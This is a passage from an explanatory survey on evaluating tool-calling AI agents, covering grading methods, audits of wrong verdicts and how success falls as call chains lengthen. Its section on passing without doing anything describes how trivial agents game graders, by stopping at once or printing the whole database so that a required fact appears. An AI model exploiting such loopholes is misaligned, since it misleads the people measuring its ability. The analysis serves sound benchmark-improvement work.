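VAKRA's program was supposed to select three-hop chains 30% of the time, which would have given an average of 2.2 calls. The lower average suggests that longer chains dropped out more often before the final test set. This may be because a question merged from three parts is harder to word naturally and so more likely to fail the model's checks.

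VAKRA is therefore better suited to comparing performance at one and two calls than to measuring it at four or five. ToolHop has more long chains, but only ten of its tasks have six calls, so one task changes the pass rate at that length by 10 percentage points. FuncBenchGen has the same number of tasks at every depth because the experimenter chooses how many to generate, with five graphs for each of ten arrangements of distractor tools.

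## How is a run graded, and how often is the verdict wrong?

A grader is a program, a language model or a combination of the two that decides whether a run passed. It can accept an unsuccessful run (a false pass) or reject a successful one (a false fail). Chains of dependent calls are hard to grade because there are often several valid routes through a task, and because a mistake in an intermediate call may not show in the final answer.

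An invented run shows how the methods differ. A customer asks a shop's agent to cancel her latest order and tell her how much she will get back. The reference solution has three calls: `find_user_by_email` returns her user ID, `list_orders` shows that her latest order is number 52 and cost $84, and `cancel_order` cancels it. The agent instead finds her by name and zip code, lists her orders, opens order 52 to check its contents and cancels it. It then tells her to expect $48. The agent canceled the right order but gave the customer the wrong amount, so the run should fail.

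### Comparing calls with a reference

The strictest graders accept a run only if its calls match those of a reference solution. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method alongside looser ones on 5,670 requests, with 1,228 tools. Its "exact match" compares tool names but not arguments. The invented run fails it because the agent looked up the customer with a different tool and made an extra call. "Inclusion" is the share of the reference tools that the agent called, which here is two out of three. The benchmark also compares the arguments and uses a language model to judge the final answer.

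The benchmark excludes tools that duplicate one another so that the right choice of tools is unambiguous, but some requests still have more than one solution. On simply worded requests with independent calls, Moonshot's Kimi K2 matched the reference exactly in 85.3% of cases but gave the right answer in 95.1%, so in at least 9.8% of cases it succeeded with different or additional tools. Exact match also passes some failed runs. When Claude 4 ran in a ReAct loop on the harder wordings, it matched the reference in 46.3% of cases but answered correctly in 41.8%, so at least 4.5% of its runs used the right tools and still failed.

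Zhou and colleagues designed M³-Bench's grader to tolerate small differences between the agent's calls and the reference calls. The grader writes each call as text and converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the similarity between each of the agent's calls and each reference call that uses the same tool, discards weak matches and finds the best one-to-one pairing. Recall is the share of reference calls that are matched, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that are matched. A third score, for order, is 1 − I/Q, where Q is the number of pairs of matched calls that come at different steps in both trajectories, and I is the number of those pairs whose order is reversed. They weight this score by recall so that an agent cannot score highly by matching only a few easy calls.

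For the invented run, recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/4. The two matched calls are in the right order, so the order score is 1, or 0.67 after weighting. The agent gets no credit for finding the customer by name, because the reference uses a different tool. The wrong refund doesn't affect these scores, because the agent made that mistake in a message, not a call.

A low score is also hard to interpret when a run is compared with only one reference solution. On M³-Bench, GPT-5 made 14.8 calls per task, while the reference solutions average 6.3. Its recall was 0.627, its precision 0.264 and its weighted order score 0.290, yet a panel of language models scored its task completion at 0.671. GPT-5 may have worked inefficiently or found other routes, or the panel may have given it credit for unsound answers. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

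### Checking the final state

A state check inspects the environment after the run and ignores the steps the agent took to get there. In the invented run, the final database is correct because order 52 is canceled and nothing else has changed. A grader that looked only at the database would therefore wrongly pass the run. τ-bench would catch the error because its check for required facts would not find "84" in the agent's messages.

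*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that covers state checks, among other methods. One item is whether the target includes every state that a successful run could reach. If a customer has two credit cards and does not mind which one receives the refund, a check against a target that names only one card will fail some good runs.

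The checklist also covers whether the grader inspects parts of the environment that the agent should have left alone. According to Zhu and colleagues, OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, inspects only the parts relevant to each task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. But a grader that compares every field may reject a run over a punctuation mark in a note.

### Repeating the calls

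VAKRA's tasks are requests for information, so the final state of the environment is weak evidence of success. Naik and colleagues instead rerun the agent's tool calls and examine the results. The grader has three stages, and a run must pass each one to reach the next.

1. A program executes the agent's calls and tests whether the results together contain everything that the reference calls returned. If the comparison is inconclusive, for example because of a difference in format, a language model decides.
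2. The language model checks that the agent's answer follows from the tool results and agrees with the reference answer.
3. If the task restricts which sources the agent may use, a program checks that it used no forbidden source.

To grade the invented run this way, the grader would have to restore the original database before repeating the cancellation. The run would then pass the first stage, because the agent retrieved the user ID, the list of orders and the confirmation. It would fail the second stage, because no tool returned $48.

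This method accepts different routes and extra calls, but it could reject a legitimate shortcut. If one tool returned the final answer directly, the agent might never retrieve the intermediate values that the first stage checks for.

Both stages use OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the models being tested. Naik and colleagues justify the choice with earlier research on models as judges. In their own human study, participants rated the questions but not the grader's verdicts.

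### Asking a language model

Some benchmarks leave the whole verdict to a language model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes one, MCP-Atlas, in which the model judges how many claims from a reference the agent's answer covers. For the invented run, the claims might be that order 52 is canceled and that the refund is $84. The answer covers one of the two, so whether the run passes depends on the threshold.

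The default grader for LiveMCPBench first asks a language model to generate key points from the task's text, then asks it to judge the trajectory and final answer against them. People have written reference steps for each task, but the grader uses these only if the first request fails. The criteria can therefore change from one grading to the next. For the invented run, the key points might require the agent to state the refund amount, but they could not specify $84 because the task's text does not include that figure. The judge would have to notice it in the tool results.

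A language model used as a judge can recognize a valid answer in an unexpected form, but it can also accept a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues give an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. It answered 53 minutes, with 45 for the walk and 8 for the drive. The judge marked this as correct, although the reference answer was 63 minutes.

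Zhou and colleagues also warn that a judge may favor models with similar training, give credit for long explanations, overlook wrong arguments, or fill in missing evidence from its own knowledge. They reduce the influence of any one judge by asking four, discarding the highest and lowest scores, and averaging the other two. Even so, their weakest model scored 0.285 for task completion while matching only 1.3% of the reference calls.

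The table shows how each method would grade the invented run, and how it would grade the same run if the agent had stated the correct refund.

| Grader | Agent says $48 | Agent says $84 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of tool names | fail | fail |
| Recall of reference calls | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Final database only | pass | pass |
| Final database and required fact | fail | pass |
| Repeated calls, then answer | fail | pass |
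| Coverage of reference claims | 0.5 | 1 |
| Judge with generated key points | uncertain | probably pass |
| **Correct verdict** | **fail** | **pass** |

### Should an agent get partial credit?

Recall and claim coverage give an agent partial credit for a task, while τ-bench scores it 1 or 0. Partial credit can show progress that a pass rate misses. On the hard wordings in TRAJECT-Bench, Claude 3.7 called 55.4% of the required tools but had the exact set in only 13.5% of cases. This suggests that it wasn't choosing tools at random and that its main difficulty was assembling the complete set.

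A high partial score does not necessarily mean that the agent was close to success. In the keyboard run from τ-bench, completing one of the two exchanges might earn half credit, even though the first exchange made the second impossible. The customer would have been better served if the agent had first asked what else he wanted to exchange.

The choice of threshold can also change how models rank. Naik and colleagues counted how many runs passed increasingly strict checks on VAKRA's 1,597 single-call questions. The table gives the percentages for four of the models.

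| Model | Correct tool | Correct tool and arguments | Correct, supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 81.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.5 | 81.8 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 76.3 | 49.5 |
| Granite 4 Small | 76.7 | 58.1 | 50.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score the same when the grader checks only as far as the tool-call arguments, but their final-answer scores differ by 10 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads IBM's Granite 4 Small by 18 points on arguments but trails it slightly on final answers. Partial scores are useful for locating errors, but they are a poor substitute for measuring task completion.

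### An audit of 496 verdicts

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of the graders of four benchmarks. Three experts examined the request, the calls, the tool results, the changes to the environment and the final message in each run to decide whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with 92 of the graders' 496 verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Grader | Agent's model | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
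|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | database comparison and checks of messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | language model, coverage of claims | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | comparison of calls and simulated state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | language model, generated key points | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

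Program-based checks had both the lowest error rate and the second highest, so neither programs nor language models were reliable as a class. The researchers closely examined 50 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, of which the grader had marked 25 as failed. It failed 20 of those because the final state did not match the target. Some agents had left out a required action. In other runs, the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request, or the test had stopped before the agent could correct an earlier action.

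Vaghasiya and colleagues also report that the grader wrongly failed eight τ²-Bench runs and wrongly passed three. Because these errors partly cancel out, the 11 wrong verdicts lowered the agent's score by five runs, or 4.5 percentage points.

One false fail came from an error in the task's expected answer. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost in total. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported $708. It made all five expected calls, and the final database matched the target. The grader still failed the run because the agent's answer did not contain the characters "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. Yano and colleagues, who checked the tasks while translating them into Japanese, independently corrected the expected total to $708.

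In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The grader passed the run because the database was unchanged, so the target must contain no return either. The experts counted the run as a failure because the agent had not done what the customer asked. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not say whether the shop's policy allowed the returns. If it did not, the transfer may have been reasonable.

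The audit is good evidence that wrong verdicts are common, but the individual error rates are less certain. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one agent on each benchmark, and the same grader might have made more or fewer errors on a different agent's runs. The three experts spent 89 hours on the runs, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. The researchers don't report how often the experts agreed before settling their differences.

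It is unclear whether all 112 runs came from the retail set. The researchers present the "1628" example as a retail task, but it concerns flights, and Yano and colleagues list it in the airline set.

The LiveMCPBench figure applies to the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini. The benchmark's paper recommends a stronger model, which may do better. Repeated runs of the whole benchmark also gave widely different scores, although some of that variation came from the agent.

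Vaghasiya and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because they offer a benchmark of their own.

### Does a stricter combination work better?

Tool-Veritas grades runs with both a state check and a language model. After each turn, a program tests conditions such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. If any required condition is false, the run fails. The language model judges only matters that are hard to express as conditions, such as whether the agent explained itself adequately, and it cannot overrule a failed condition. An agent may correct a call that returned an error, and the benchmark records such repairs separately from successes at the first attempt.

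Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and again asked experts to judge the runs. The grader agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%) and wrongly failed the other 19.

| Model | Passes according to experts | Passes according to the grader | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64 | 61 | 3 |
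| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 37 | 4 |

The agreement is higher than in the audit of the other four benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different, and Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison. The experts judged only 55 of the 420 runs unsuccessful, so the grader had few chances to pass a failed run.

The table also shows that grading errors can affect models unevenly. The experts scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 equally, but the grader scored them four tasks apart. The experts scored MiniMax M3 two tasks higher than GLM-5, but the grader scored those two equally. The counts are too small to establish that the grader is systematically harder on some models, but a modest number of errors can create or remove a lead.

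### Passing without doing anything

The unchanged database in the return example is part of a wider problem with τ-bench. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow changes, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that stops immediately, without looking anything up or sending a message, passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o's original airline score was lower, at about 35%.

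GPT-4o may have deserved some of its passes. An agent that reads the ticket's conditions, applies the policy and explains the refusal should pass, and it also leaves the database unchanged. The state check cannot distinguish that agent from one that did nothing. A benchmark could distinguish them by also requiring the agent to look up the ticket or tell the customer why it cannot help.

Zhu and colleagues found another loophole in the search for required facts. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the database does not change and the required fact is trivial, such as the number 4. An agent that prints the entire database will include that fact somewhere, and passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. A simple search for a number also ignores the words around it, so a message that the refund is "not $84" would satisfy a check for "84".

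These results come from a three-part checklist for checking whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, whether the grader's verdict reflects real success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its limitations. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task design, seven had flaws in grading, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Among other things, they recommend publishing the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Without that score, readers can't tell that an agent scoring 35% did worse than the 38% earned by doing nothing.

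### What is still wrong with τ-bench?

Cuadron and colleagues revised τ-bench in 2025, but Yano and colleagues still had to repair 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks when they built the Japanese version in 2026.

In several of these tasks, the instruction did not say which payment method the customer wanted, so an agent could match the target only by chance. The instruction for one airline task specified a trip of at most three hours, but the target included a flight of seven and a half hours. Three retail tasks required the agent to refuse an exchange for an identical item, although the policy contained no such rule.

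Zhu and colleagues had given τ-bench full marks for having a verified reference and solvable tasks, based on how its developers described their checks. Yano and colleagues found the faults by having GLM-5.2 attempt each task three times and examining those it failed at least twice. This method finds tasks where good work is marked as a failure, but it is unlikely to find those where bad work passes. It can also miss faults in tasks that GLM-5.2 happened to pass.

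The repairs raised strong models' scores substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its runs on the six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions. The change of language cannot easily explain the increase, because on the 41 airline tasks that needed no changes, the same model scored lower in Japanese (85.4%) than in English (95.1%). The 27.8% and 77.8% figures are each based on only 18 runs.

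Faulty tasks also cap an agent's score. An agent that solved the other 44 airline tasks every time but failed all six faulty ones would score 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both scored 87.3% on the English version after Yano and colleagues corrected an error in how the benchmark combines its results, so further improvement in the models would hardly show.

The error affected runs where the agent returned an empty response or a tool call that the program could not read. τ-bench treated these as technical faults, retried up to three times and then left the run out of the average. But a model that produces no usable output has failed the customer. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty response and still scored 93.3%, the highest of eleven models. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest of the eleven.

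### How wrong verdicts change a score

A simple formula shows how false passes and false fails affect a pass rate. Let p be the share of runs that truly succeed. Let f be the false-fail rate, the share of successful runs that the grader rejects, and g the false-pass rate, the share of unsuccessful runs that it accepts. A run can receive a pass in two ways: it succeeds and the grader accepts it, which happens with probability p(1 − f), or it fails and the grader accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)g. The observed pass rate q is the sum:

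q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

GPT-4o mini's results on Tool-Veritas provide a check on the formula. The experts accepted 64 of its 70 runs, so p is 91.4%. The grader rejected 6 of those 64, so f is 9.4%, and g is zero. The formula gives an observed rate of 82.9%, or 58 out of 70.

Rearranging the formula gives q = g + (1 − f − g)p. A perfect agent scores 1 − f, and an agent that never succeeds scores g. If f and g are the same for two agents, the difference between their observed scores is the difference between their true success rates multiplied by 1 − f − g, and the better agent stays ahead as long as f + g < 1. With f = 10% and g = 5%, true rates of 70% and 65% become observed rates of 64.5% and 60.25%.

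If a grader fails a share f of successful runs and passes a share g of unsuccessful ones, an observed pass rate q implies a true success rate of p = (q − g)/(1 − f − g). Zhu and colleagues recommend the correction p = e + (1 − 2e)q, where e is the chance that a given verdict is wrong, whether it was a pass or a fail. Their example is BIRD, the database collection behind VAKRA, in which a check of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. With this value of e, an observed rate of 80% implies a true rate of 73%. If 11.65% is instead the value of both f and g, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 89%. The right correction therefore depends on whether an audit measured error rates among passes and fails or among successful and unsuccessful runs.

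A grader's error rates can differ between agents, because agents succeed and fail in different ways. Suppose agent A actually succeeds in 70% of runs. It sometimes takes unusual routes, so the grader rejects 10% of its successes. When it fails, it usually changes the wrong record, and the grader accepts only 5% of its failures. Agent B succeeds in 65% of runs and follows the expected route, so the grader rejects only 2% of its successes. But when it is unsure, it gives up and leaves the database unchanged, and the grader accepts 20% of its failures.

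| | True pass rate | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Observed pass rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 10% | 5% | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 64.5% | 8.5% |
| Agent B | 65% | 2% | 20% | 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 70.7% | 8.3% |

Agent A is better by 5 percentage points but appears worse by 6.2. The overall share of wrong verdicts is almost the same for both agents, so an audit would have to count false passes and false fails separately for each agent to detect the reversal. The July 2026 audit reports the direction of the errors only for τ²-Bench, where it tested just one agent, so it cannot show whether wrong verdicts have reversed any published ranking on the four benchmarks.

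## How does success change as the chain of calls gets longer?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability q, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. It completes n steps with probability qⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish 77% of five-step tasks but only 36% of twenty-step tasks. At 99%, it would finish 95% of five-step tasks and 82% of twenty-step tasks, so a small gain in reliability per step matters most on long tasks.

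In general, the chance of completing a chain without a mistake is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where qₖ is the chance of getting step k right when every earlier step was right. In the simple model, all these chances are equal and an agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents depart from this model in several ways.

An agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If a step succeeds on the first attempt with probability q, and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that the step ends correctly rises to q + (1 − q)r. With q at 95% and r at one half, the agent finishes 60% of twenty-step tasks instead of 36%. Success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the rate of decline now depends on how often steps are correct after any repairs.

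Some mistakes also cause others, as when an agent finds the wrong customer and then looks up the wrong orders. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right until its first mistake, and gets every later step wrong, it completes 60% of ten-step tasks. But only 76.2% of its calls are correct, and raising that figure to the tenth power predicts a success rate of about 7%. Accuracy averaged over all calls is therefore the wrong value to use for q.

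Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of the tasks and 80% on the other half, it completes 64% of five-step tasks. Assuming the same success rate for every step, we would then expect it to complete 17% of twenty-step tasks. It would actually complete 41%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

### GPT-5 with 5, 10 and 20 functions

FuncBenchGen, which generates artificial tasks, can be used to test the simple model. Maekawa and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 72.5% of 200 tasks with five required functions, 38.2% of 450 tasks with ten, and 15.0% of 500 tasks with twenty. The fifth root of 72.5% gives a step rate of 93.8%, which is used to calculate the predictions in the table. The last two columns repeat the calculation for the tasks without distractor tools.

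| Required functions | GPT-5, all tasks | Predicted | GPT-5, no distractors | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | (fitted) | 80.0% | (fitted) |
| 10 | 38.2% | 52.6% | 28.9% | 64.0% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 41.0% |

GPT-5 did much worse on long tasks than a constant success rate per step predicts. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with the uncertainty in the five-function result, the predicted success rate for twenty functions is about 19% to 38%, and the actual rate was lower. Steps became less reliable between five and ten functions and then stayed about the same, with an implied success rate per step of 90.8% at ten functions and 91.0% at twenty.

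Other models did better than predicted. GPT-5-mini passed 16.0% of five-function tasks, so a constant rate predicts less than one success in 500 attempts with twenty functions, but the model succeeded 21 times. A likely reason is that the tasks vary in difficulty. Some twenty-function tasks have short chains, which even a weak model can sometimes solve.

Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.3 calls in its failed runs with ten or twenty functions, so it usually stopped near the start, and accumulating errors do not explain its failures. GPT-5 made more calls, averaging 13.0 in failed ten-function runs and 23.7 in failed twenty-function runs. Both averages are well below the limits of 20 and 40 calls, so reaching the limit was probably not the usual reason it failed.

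### Depth and distractor tools

Tasks with more functions were also deeper, with an average depth of 3.5 calls for five functions, 6 for ten and 11 for twenty. To separate the effect of depth from that of the number of functions, Maekawa and colleagues also compared tasks that all had ten functions but differed in depth. GPT-5 passed nearly 90% of tasks at a depth of 2, where nine functions each supply an input to the tenth, but fewer than 30% at depths from 5 to 9. These tasks all required the same number of calls, so that number cannot explain the drop.

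At depth 2, the agent can use values from the request to make nine calls in one round, then make the last call. In a deeper task, it must work out which function can use each new value, and a wrong value affects everything after it. Success rose slightly at depths 9 and 10, where the graph is close to a single chain. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that fewer branches make each decision simpler. With 50 runs at each depth, however, the rise could be due to chance.

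The comparison may exaggerate the effect of depth. FuncBenchGen adds random links between the required functions, but it cannot add any to a task of depth 2 without making the task deeper. The deeper tasks may therefore have functions that need more inputs, as well as longer chains.

Small models show a similar contrast between independent and dependent calls. In tests by Popescu and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B wrote correct sets of independent calls in about 90% of the Berkeley leaderboard's parallel tasks, but got the right result in only 34.5% of NESTFUL's nested tasks. In NESTFUL, it scored 0.979 out of 1 for naming the right functions and 0.774 for their arguments. These are different benchmarks with different graders, so the contrast is only suggestive.

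Distractor tools had less consistent effects than depth. Adding 10, 20 or 40 of them lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate at every length, for example from 65.0% to 44.4% with five functions. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 80.0% to 71.7% with five functions but rose from 28.9% to 39.3% with ten.

These averages combine connected distractors, which accept a required function's output, with disconnected ones. Maekawa and colleagues found that connected distractors did the most harm to nearly all the models. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none. The researchers speculate that the extra tools prompted it to choose more carefully, but they had only 115 runs without distractors, so the baseline is imprecise.

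The harm from distractors also depended on how much the model reasoned before acting. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 passed more than half of the five-function tasks without distractors, but fewer than 20% in each condition with them.

### What do newer models do?

Several generations of models have followed GPT-5, so its 15% is out of date. VAKRA has newer results, but on much shorter chains. The table compares its scores on single-call questions with those on multi-hop questions, nearly all of which need two calls. The two middle columns show predicted scores for two calls.

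| Model | Single call | Single-call score squared | Two calls and one answer | Multi-hop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 49.6% | 57.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 36.4% | 49.3% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 24.5% | 37.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 22.6% | 34.8% | 32.7% |
| Granite 4 Small | 50.0% | 25.0% | 29.1% | 26.2% |

All five models did better on two-call questions than their squared single-call scores predict. One reason is that squaring counts the final answer twice. To pass a single-call question, an agent must make a correct call (probability a) and write a correct answer from the result (probability s), so it passes with probability a × s. A two-call question needs two correct calls but still only one answer, so the probability of passing is a² × s. This prediction is close for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5.1 and Granite, somewhat high for GPT-5.5,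 and far too high for Gemini 3 Flash.

According to *Inside VAKRA* (2026), an article that accompanied the benchmark, every model did best with one hop, worse with two, and worse again with three or more. Naik and colleagues report that every model except GPT-5.5 lost over half of its accuracy as the chains lengthened.

The evidence for the last part of this decline is weak. Fewer than 120 of the 869 questions, and possibly fewer than 40, need three or more calls. A 25% pass rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 33% on 120 questions and about 14% to 40% on 40. The decline's appearance in every model adds only limited support, because all the models answered the same few questions and a handful of unusually hard ones would lower every model's score.

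Some agents, such as Llama 3.3 70B, usually stopped after the first call, averaging only 1.13 calls on multi-hop questions. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.19 calls and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 8.15, far more than the questions require, so they had room to correct mistakes.

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper and follows citations to find the one or two others that contain the evidence. All 19 models found the full evidence less often when they needed two papers.

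If a model opens each required paper independently, its success rate on two-paper questions should be the square of its rate on one-paper questions. This prediction is close for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro opened the required paper in 86.8% of one-paper questions, which predicts 75.3% for two papers, and it opened both in 75.2% of two-paper questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the prediction is 76.2% and the result 77.7%. The formula fails for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which opened the required paper in 47.0% of one-paper questions and both papers in 46.0% of two-paper questions, compared with a prediction of 22.1%. It seems to have found either both papers or neither. The one-paper and two-paper questions are different items, so the close fit for the strongest models could be partly luck.

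### Are longer tasks harder because they are longer?

Longer tasks tend to differ from shorter ones in more than length. In VAKRA, the single-call questions are those that Naik and colleagues could not connect to any others, so they may also differ from the multi-call questions in subject matter and wording.

Results from business tasks show how much these other differences can matter. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 customer and staff requests in five domains. They ran each model 20 times per task and checked the final state of the records. The table lists the domains by average number of actions per task.

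| Domain | Actions per task | Words of policy | Pass rate, 14 models | Pass rate, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.4 | 945 | 58.8% | 80.7% |
| Car insurance | 4.7 | 2,471 | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 5.8 | 1,747 | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Bank IT support | 6.7 | 3,392 | 37.4% | 70.6% |
| Hotel and travel booking | 8.8 | 3,684 | 39.6% | 50.0% |

Car insurance tasks are only slightly longer than retail tasks, but their average pass rate was over 25 percentage points lower. Booking tasks are the longest and had the second-highest average. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better on retail tasks because they are more familiar with standard shopping procedures. Retail also has the shortest policy. Booking was the hardest domain for Claude Opus 5, so length may matter more once a model can handle the other difficulties, but five domains are too few to tell.

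The same problem affects *FDABench* (2025), a benchmark of data analysis tasks. Features of the dependency graph, such as deep chains and branches, tracked performance more closely than the tasks' difficulty labels did. But the harder tasks also had more difficult database queries and needed more specialist knowledge, so the graph may not have caused the lower scores.

Fixed limits can also penalize long tasks. In AgentHop, each run ends after 20 turns or 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and tool calls count toward a separate limit. Gemini 3 Flash reached the token limit without answering in 27.7% of runs. If a benchmark sets the same limit for short and long tasks, it measures how efficiently agents work as well as how accurately they answer, and efficiency affects scores more as tasks get longer.

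Researchers can separate the effect of chain length from that of difficulty by holding one constant. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed their multi-hop tasks at three dependent calls and varied the difficulty of the content. Across their benchmark, easy tasks use small numbers or well-known facts, while hard ones use trillion-scale arithmetic or invented entities. A study of length needs to do the reverse and build chains of several lengths from steps of the same kind and difficulty.

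The evaluation should also keep the available tools, the grader and the allowance for each required call the same, and include enough tasks at each length to measure a difference. One way to match the tasks closely is to start with a long chain and give the agent the results of its first few steps. For example, an agent could face the same six-call task with none, two or four of the calls already done. The evaluation should vary depth and the number of calls separately, as FuncBenchGen's ten-function tasks do, because the pass rate for "ten calls" could be nearly 90% or less than 30% depending on depth.

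### Where do chains break?

Published breakdowns of failures appear to disagree. Naik and colleagues locate the main weakness in entity matching and grounding rather than in the mechanics of calling tools. Entity matching means passing the right person, place or thing from one result to the next call, and an answer is grounded if the tool results support it. Li and colleagues attribute 79.9% of failures, averaged over 14 models, to "Tool Usage". In The Amazing Agent Race, Kim and colleagues find that the most common failure is not reaching the right page.

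These categories overlap. Suppose an agent reads in a booking record that a customer will land at Heathrow, and passes "Heathrow" to a weather tool that accepts only the code LHR. The tool finds nothing, and the agent makes up a forecast. VAKRA's analysis would record this as a wrong argument value. ThinkingBox would probably record it as a tool usage failure, because that category includes failed lookups that the agent does not recover from. If the agent had needed the lookup to find its next page, The Amazing Agent Race might count it as a navigation failure.

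The breakdowns also count different things and use different rules to choose a label.

| Benchmark | What it counts | How it assigns a label | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAKRA, single-call questions | questions | earliest stage that failed | varies; final answer for GPT-5.5 |
| ThinkingBox | failed runs | one dominant sign in the trajectory | tool usage, 79.9% of failures |
| The Amazing Agent Race, linear tasks | all runs | whether the agent reached the pages and used the tools | navigation, 31% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini |
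| FuncBenchGen | faulty calls | first of four checks that failed | value not yet known, 79.6% with GPT-5 |

On VAKRA's single-call questions, GPT-5.5 failed 29.6% of the time. It chose the wrong tool in 24% of those failures, gave wrong or missing arguments in 37%, and made the right call but gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 39%. Tool use was therefore the main problem only if argument errors count as tool errors.

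For multi-hop questions, Naik and colleagues checked whether the model carried the right value from one call into the next. GPT-5.5 did so in 59.9% of 790 questions, and GPT-OSS-120B in 29.1%. A model that makes the wrong first call may never see the right value, so some of the failures are probably errors in choosing tools. Carrying a value from a document into a database call was harder. GPT-5.5 did this in 16 of 58 questions, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, in 19.

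ThinkingBox's largest category includes not only badly written calls but also failing to recover from an error message, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and carrying on as if an action had worked. The other categories are changing a record wrongly (10.3% of failures on average), leaving the customer's request unresolved (7.0%) and never making a needed change (2.9%). Li and colleagues describe the labels as observable signs, not unique causes. For example, if an agent misreads a name and gets a "not found" message, the message is easy to detect in the trajectory but the misreading is not.

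Tool usage accounted for a larger share of failures for GPT-6 Astra (97.0%) than for o3-pro, an older OpenAI model (67.4%). But GPT-6 Astra failed only 41.7% of its runs, while o3-pro failed 80.7%, so tool usage failures made up a smaller share of all runs for GPT-6 Astra (about 40%) than for o3-pro (54%).

FuncBenchGen's labels have a different limitation, since calling a distractor does not count as an error. In one failed run, GPT-5 obtained a correct value with its fifth call, called a distractor with its seventh, and used the distractor's output in place of the correct value in its ninth. Only the ninth call counts as faulty, although the seventh contributed to the mistake. GPT-5 made 6,054 faulty calls in 1,150 runs, an average of more than five per run, which is consistent with one mistake often leading to others.

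Changing one part of the process and rerunning the tasks gives better evidence about causes than labels do. Maekawa and colleagues made every function return a list of all the values obtained so far, alongside its own result. The list contained no new information, but GPT-5's pass rate on five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3% (from 50 to 65 of 80 runs), so losing track of known values must have caused a good part of its failures. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 improved only slightly or got slightly worse.

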